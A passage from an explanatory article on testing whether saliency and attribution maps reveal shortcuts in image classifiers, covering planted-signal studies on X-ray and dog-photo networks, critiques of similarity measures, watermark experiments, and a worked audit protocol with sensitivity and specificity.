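They also ran the grid through an unmodified network, where all four photographs can influence every class score. For the input pixels, gradient methods were nearly as likely to give positive scores outside the correct quarter as inside it. But this test has no known answer, because two breeds of dog share features and a map that highlights both may be right. Blurring the maps from integrated gradients greatly improved their scores on this test but slightly lowered them on DiFull, because the blur spread credit across the borders into photographs that had no influence.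 A user who saw only the results for the unmodified network might think that blurring had made the maps more faithful.

### Planting a signal

Most auditors worry that a network has learned a shortcut nobody suspects, a case that handmade and disconnected networks do not resemble. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created networks with shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

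They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by measuring its *spurious score*. This is the probability that adding the signal to an image the network had assigned to another class changes the prediction to the signal's associated class. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Their measures compare pairs of maps by structural similarity, for which they regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age and the hospital tag.

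| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

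The first two rows are the most damaging. Someone who suspects that the network relies on the tag will find it highlighted in the map, but the tag is highlighted almost as strongly when the network doesn't rely on it. For the dogs, the plain gradient resembled the tag more closely in the normal network (0.76) than in the spurious one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

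A gradient map that highlights the tag may still show the derivative correctly. A spurious score below 0.1 means that adding the whole tag rarely changes the prediction to the associated class, but the network's output may still respond to slight changes at the tag's edges. People are wrong, however, to conclude from the map that the tag decides the class.

The last row shows the case of an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the shortcut in this case. That is hard to infer from the numbers alone, because a similarity of 0.37 means the two networks' maps look rather different. To interpret that score, we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are, since separately trained networks may differ for many reasons.

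The experiment with people supports the conclusion more directly. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. For a network that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps seem to have made the unwarned participants more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. The only median below 3 was a 2, from warned participants who saw scores for named concepts, including the spurious one, instead of maps.

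### Replies and newer tests

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures. In a toy example, they compared ideal maps, which highlight exactly what each network uses, with maps of pure noise. On the measure for images without the signal, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996, so the measure couldn't distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

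One proposed test is to train a classifier to guess from a single map whether the network behind it is spurious. For each of three signals, researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, then tested the classifier on maps from 60 networks it hadn't seen. It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On images of the affected class without the signal, its accuracy was between 84% and 90%.

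Heat maps therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even when the shortcut isn't visible in the image. But the classifier learned from labelled maps of networks with the same shortcut, so whoever trained it already knew what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see this evidence, so this result doesn't contradict the negative finding about uninformed users.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a different version of the experiment and reached a harsher conclusion. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. The researchers then measured how much importance five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, gave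 to the watermarked area. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect what stands out in the image. Some of the credit given to the watermark may be deserved, though, because it also affected the outputs of networks that had never seen one in training. Their AUROC on the balanced set was 0.87 when the test images had a watermark, instead of 0.90. The study also took the absolute value of every score, which discards whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog" or "cat". Even so, 3% is very little for networks that differ so much in how they use the watermark. The study didn't test the plain gradient, so it isn't direct evidence about that method.

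The case of the horse photographs now looks less conclusive, because a map that highlights a watermark is good evidence of a shortcut only if the same method does not highlight the watermark in networks that don't use it.

Other recent work relies less on people inspecting maps. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, automate the search for shortcut regions, partly because networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan even though clinicians generally can't see how. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of particular training images and report finding shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attributions missed. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attributions to choose what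 to mask or suppress in a fixed network, and then makes that intervention. These methods may find better candidate shortcuts, but an auditor still has to confirm each one by changing the input or the network.

### An audit of one model

Suppose a hospital auditor wants to use saliency maps to check a network that reads knee X-rays. The auditor should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "If the map puts at least a fifth of its score on a region, replacing that region with the average grey will lower the log-odds of arthritis by at least 1." This claim includes the output, the change and the filler. If the method needs a baseline, the auditor should include that too.

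The next step is to create cases with known answers. An easy way is to put a fixed mask in front of the network that turns one corner of every image grey. The original pixels in that corner then have no effect on the output, so the auditor can count any nonzero score the map gives them as an error. The plain gradient always passes this test unless the code has a bug, so the test is mainly useful for other methods.

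To plant a signal, the auditor has to train copies of the network, some with the signal and some without, using the same architecture and data as the original. The signals should include one that is hard to see. The auditor can confirm which copies use a signal by adding it to new images, and Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 are a reasonable start. The person who judges the maps must not know which copies are which or what the signal is, because otherwise the test measures only how well the maps confirm a suspicion.

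The auditor then tests the claim on the original network. On a random sample of X-rays, they replace the highlighted region and, separately, a low-scoring region of the same size, then compare the changes in log-odds. If the claim is about small changes, they should instead move the features slightly in both directions and compare the results with the gradient's prediction.

The auditor should report misses and false alarms separately, with the number of cases. If the judge flags 15 of 20 spurious copies and 8 of 20 normal ones, the sensitivity is 0.75 and the specificity is 0.6. These add up to 1.35, compared with 1 for guessing, so the maps help. But reporting only the 15 successes would hide a false alarm rate of 40%. The rates are also uncertain when the sample is small. Even if the judge caught all 20 spurious copies, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence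 level. The rates apply only to the kinds of signal that the auditor planted, so success with hospital tags would be no reason to expect success with a blurred background.
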